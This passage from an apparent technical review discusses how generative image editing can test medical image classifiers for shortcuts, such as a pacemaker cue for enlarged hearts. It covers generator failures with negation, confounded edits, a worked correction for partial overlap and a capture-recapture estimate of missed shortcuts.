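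If a tester asks for a plate without food and the generator draws food anyway, the probe will probably miss the target model's reliance on the food. For colors, the tester can avoid the negation by asking for a blue cup instead of a non-red one. Generating several images and discarding the incorrect ones also helps. At a success rate of 31.3%, at least one of four images would be correct 78% of the time if failures were independent. But if the generator always draws food on plates, more attempts will not help.

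*FineGRAIN* (2025) also lists exact object counts among the things that generators get wrong, and in the tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, extra copies of an object accounted for 15.0% of failed statements. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025) reviews failures with negation, counting and spatial relations, and reports that accuracy drops sharply when a prompt combines them. In NegT2IBench, no generator satisfied more than 8.4% of prompts with two positive and two negated statements. A tester looking for a shortcut that appears only when several conditions hold at once may therefore get very few usable images.

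These studies tested images generated from text. An image-editing model that starts from a real photograph has less to generate, but it can still fail to remove the cue.

### Learning about a dataset from unintended edits

A generator's unwanted associations can also suggest attributes to test. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on 170,333 chest X-rays, with descriptions giving each patient's age, race, sex and findings. It then edits X-rays using LANCE's method, specifying only the attribute to change and leaving the generator to fill in the rest.

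When prompted for an X-ray without an enlarged heart, the generator also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. The training labels mentioned only "support devices", so the generator had apparently learned a link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers that the labels did not record. The link has a medical basis, since patients with enlarged hearts may receive pacemakers and pacing can enlarge the heart. But some patients need a pacemaker for other reasons, so making the heart smaller in the image should not automatically remove the device.

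Kumar and colleagues support this finding with example images but do not report how often the pacemaker disappeared. They also did not test whether a disease classifier used the pacemaker. The edits are best treated as a source of hypotheses. A tester could check this one by marking the pacemakers in a sample of real X-rays and comparing how often they appear in patients with and without enlarged hearts.

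### When the generator and target model share a correlation

The same association can hide a shortcut if the target model has learned it too, which is a particular risk when researchers train both models on the same collection. Suppose all the original X-rays show both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, and a tester wants to know which of the two the classifier uses to detect enlarged hearts.

| Requested edit | What the generator changes | Classifier that uses the heart | Classifier that uses the pacemaker |
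|---|---|---|---|
| Make the heart normal | Heart only | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
| Make the heart normal | Heart and pacemaker | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Remove the pacemaker | Pacemaker only | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
| Remove the pacemaker | Heart and pacemaker | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |

If the generator always changes the heart and the pacemaker together, the faulty classifier, which relies on the pacemaker, gives the same results as the sound one, which relies on the heart. The faulty classifier therefore looks sound in the test meant to correct the heart, and the sound one looks faulty in the test meant to remove the pacemaker.

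A reconstruction control does not help, because the reconstruction contains both the enlarged heart and the pacemaker. A separate classifier that checks the edits may not help either, since it may have learned the same shortcut.

Partial overlap is easier to correct. Let α be the amount by which correcting the heart alone lowers the target model's score, and β the amount for removing the pacemaker alone. Suppose reviewers find that the generator removes the pacemaker in 80% of the heart edits and makes the heart normal in 30% of the pacemaker edits. If the effects simply add, the average drops are

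Heart edits: α + 0.8β

Pacemaker edits: β + 0.3α

If the measured drops are 0.60 and 0.56, solving the equations gives α = 0.20 and β = 0.50. The pacemaker has the larger effect, even though the heart edits caused the larger drop. If the generator changed both attributes every time, both equations would give only α + β, and more images would not help separate them.

### Ways to widen coverage

The most direct remedy is to obtain images in which one attribute appears without the other. Masks like RadEdit's can produce them, but only for a cue that somebody already suspects. Unintended edits like those in the Kumar study could help identify what the masks should protect. A generator trained on another hospital's data may also have learned different associations, although a link with a medical cause, such as the one between pacemakers and enlarged hearts, is likely to appear in that data too.

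Combining sources of proposals should also help, since DiffEx and StylEx each listed attributes that the other did not. The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts both searches missed. Suppose experts find ten shortcuts in a model and an automated search finds eight, including four of the experts' ten. The automated search found 40% of the experts' shortcuts. If it also found 40% of all shortcuts, there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total. The two searches found 14 between them, so they missed about six.

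Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the searches are independent, but language models learn from what people write and tend to propose the same familiar attributes. This increases the overlap between searches and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes cues that neither search could find, such as a scanner's texture.
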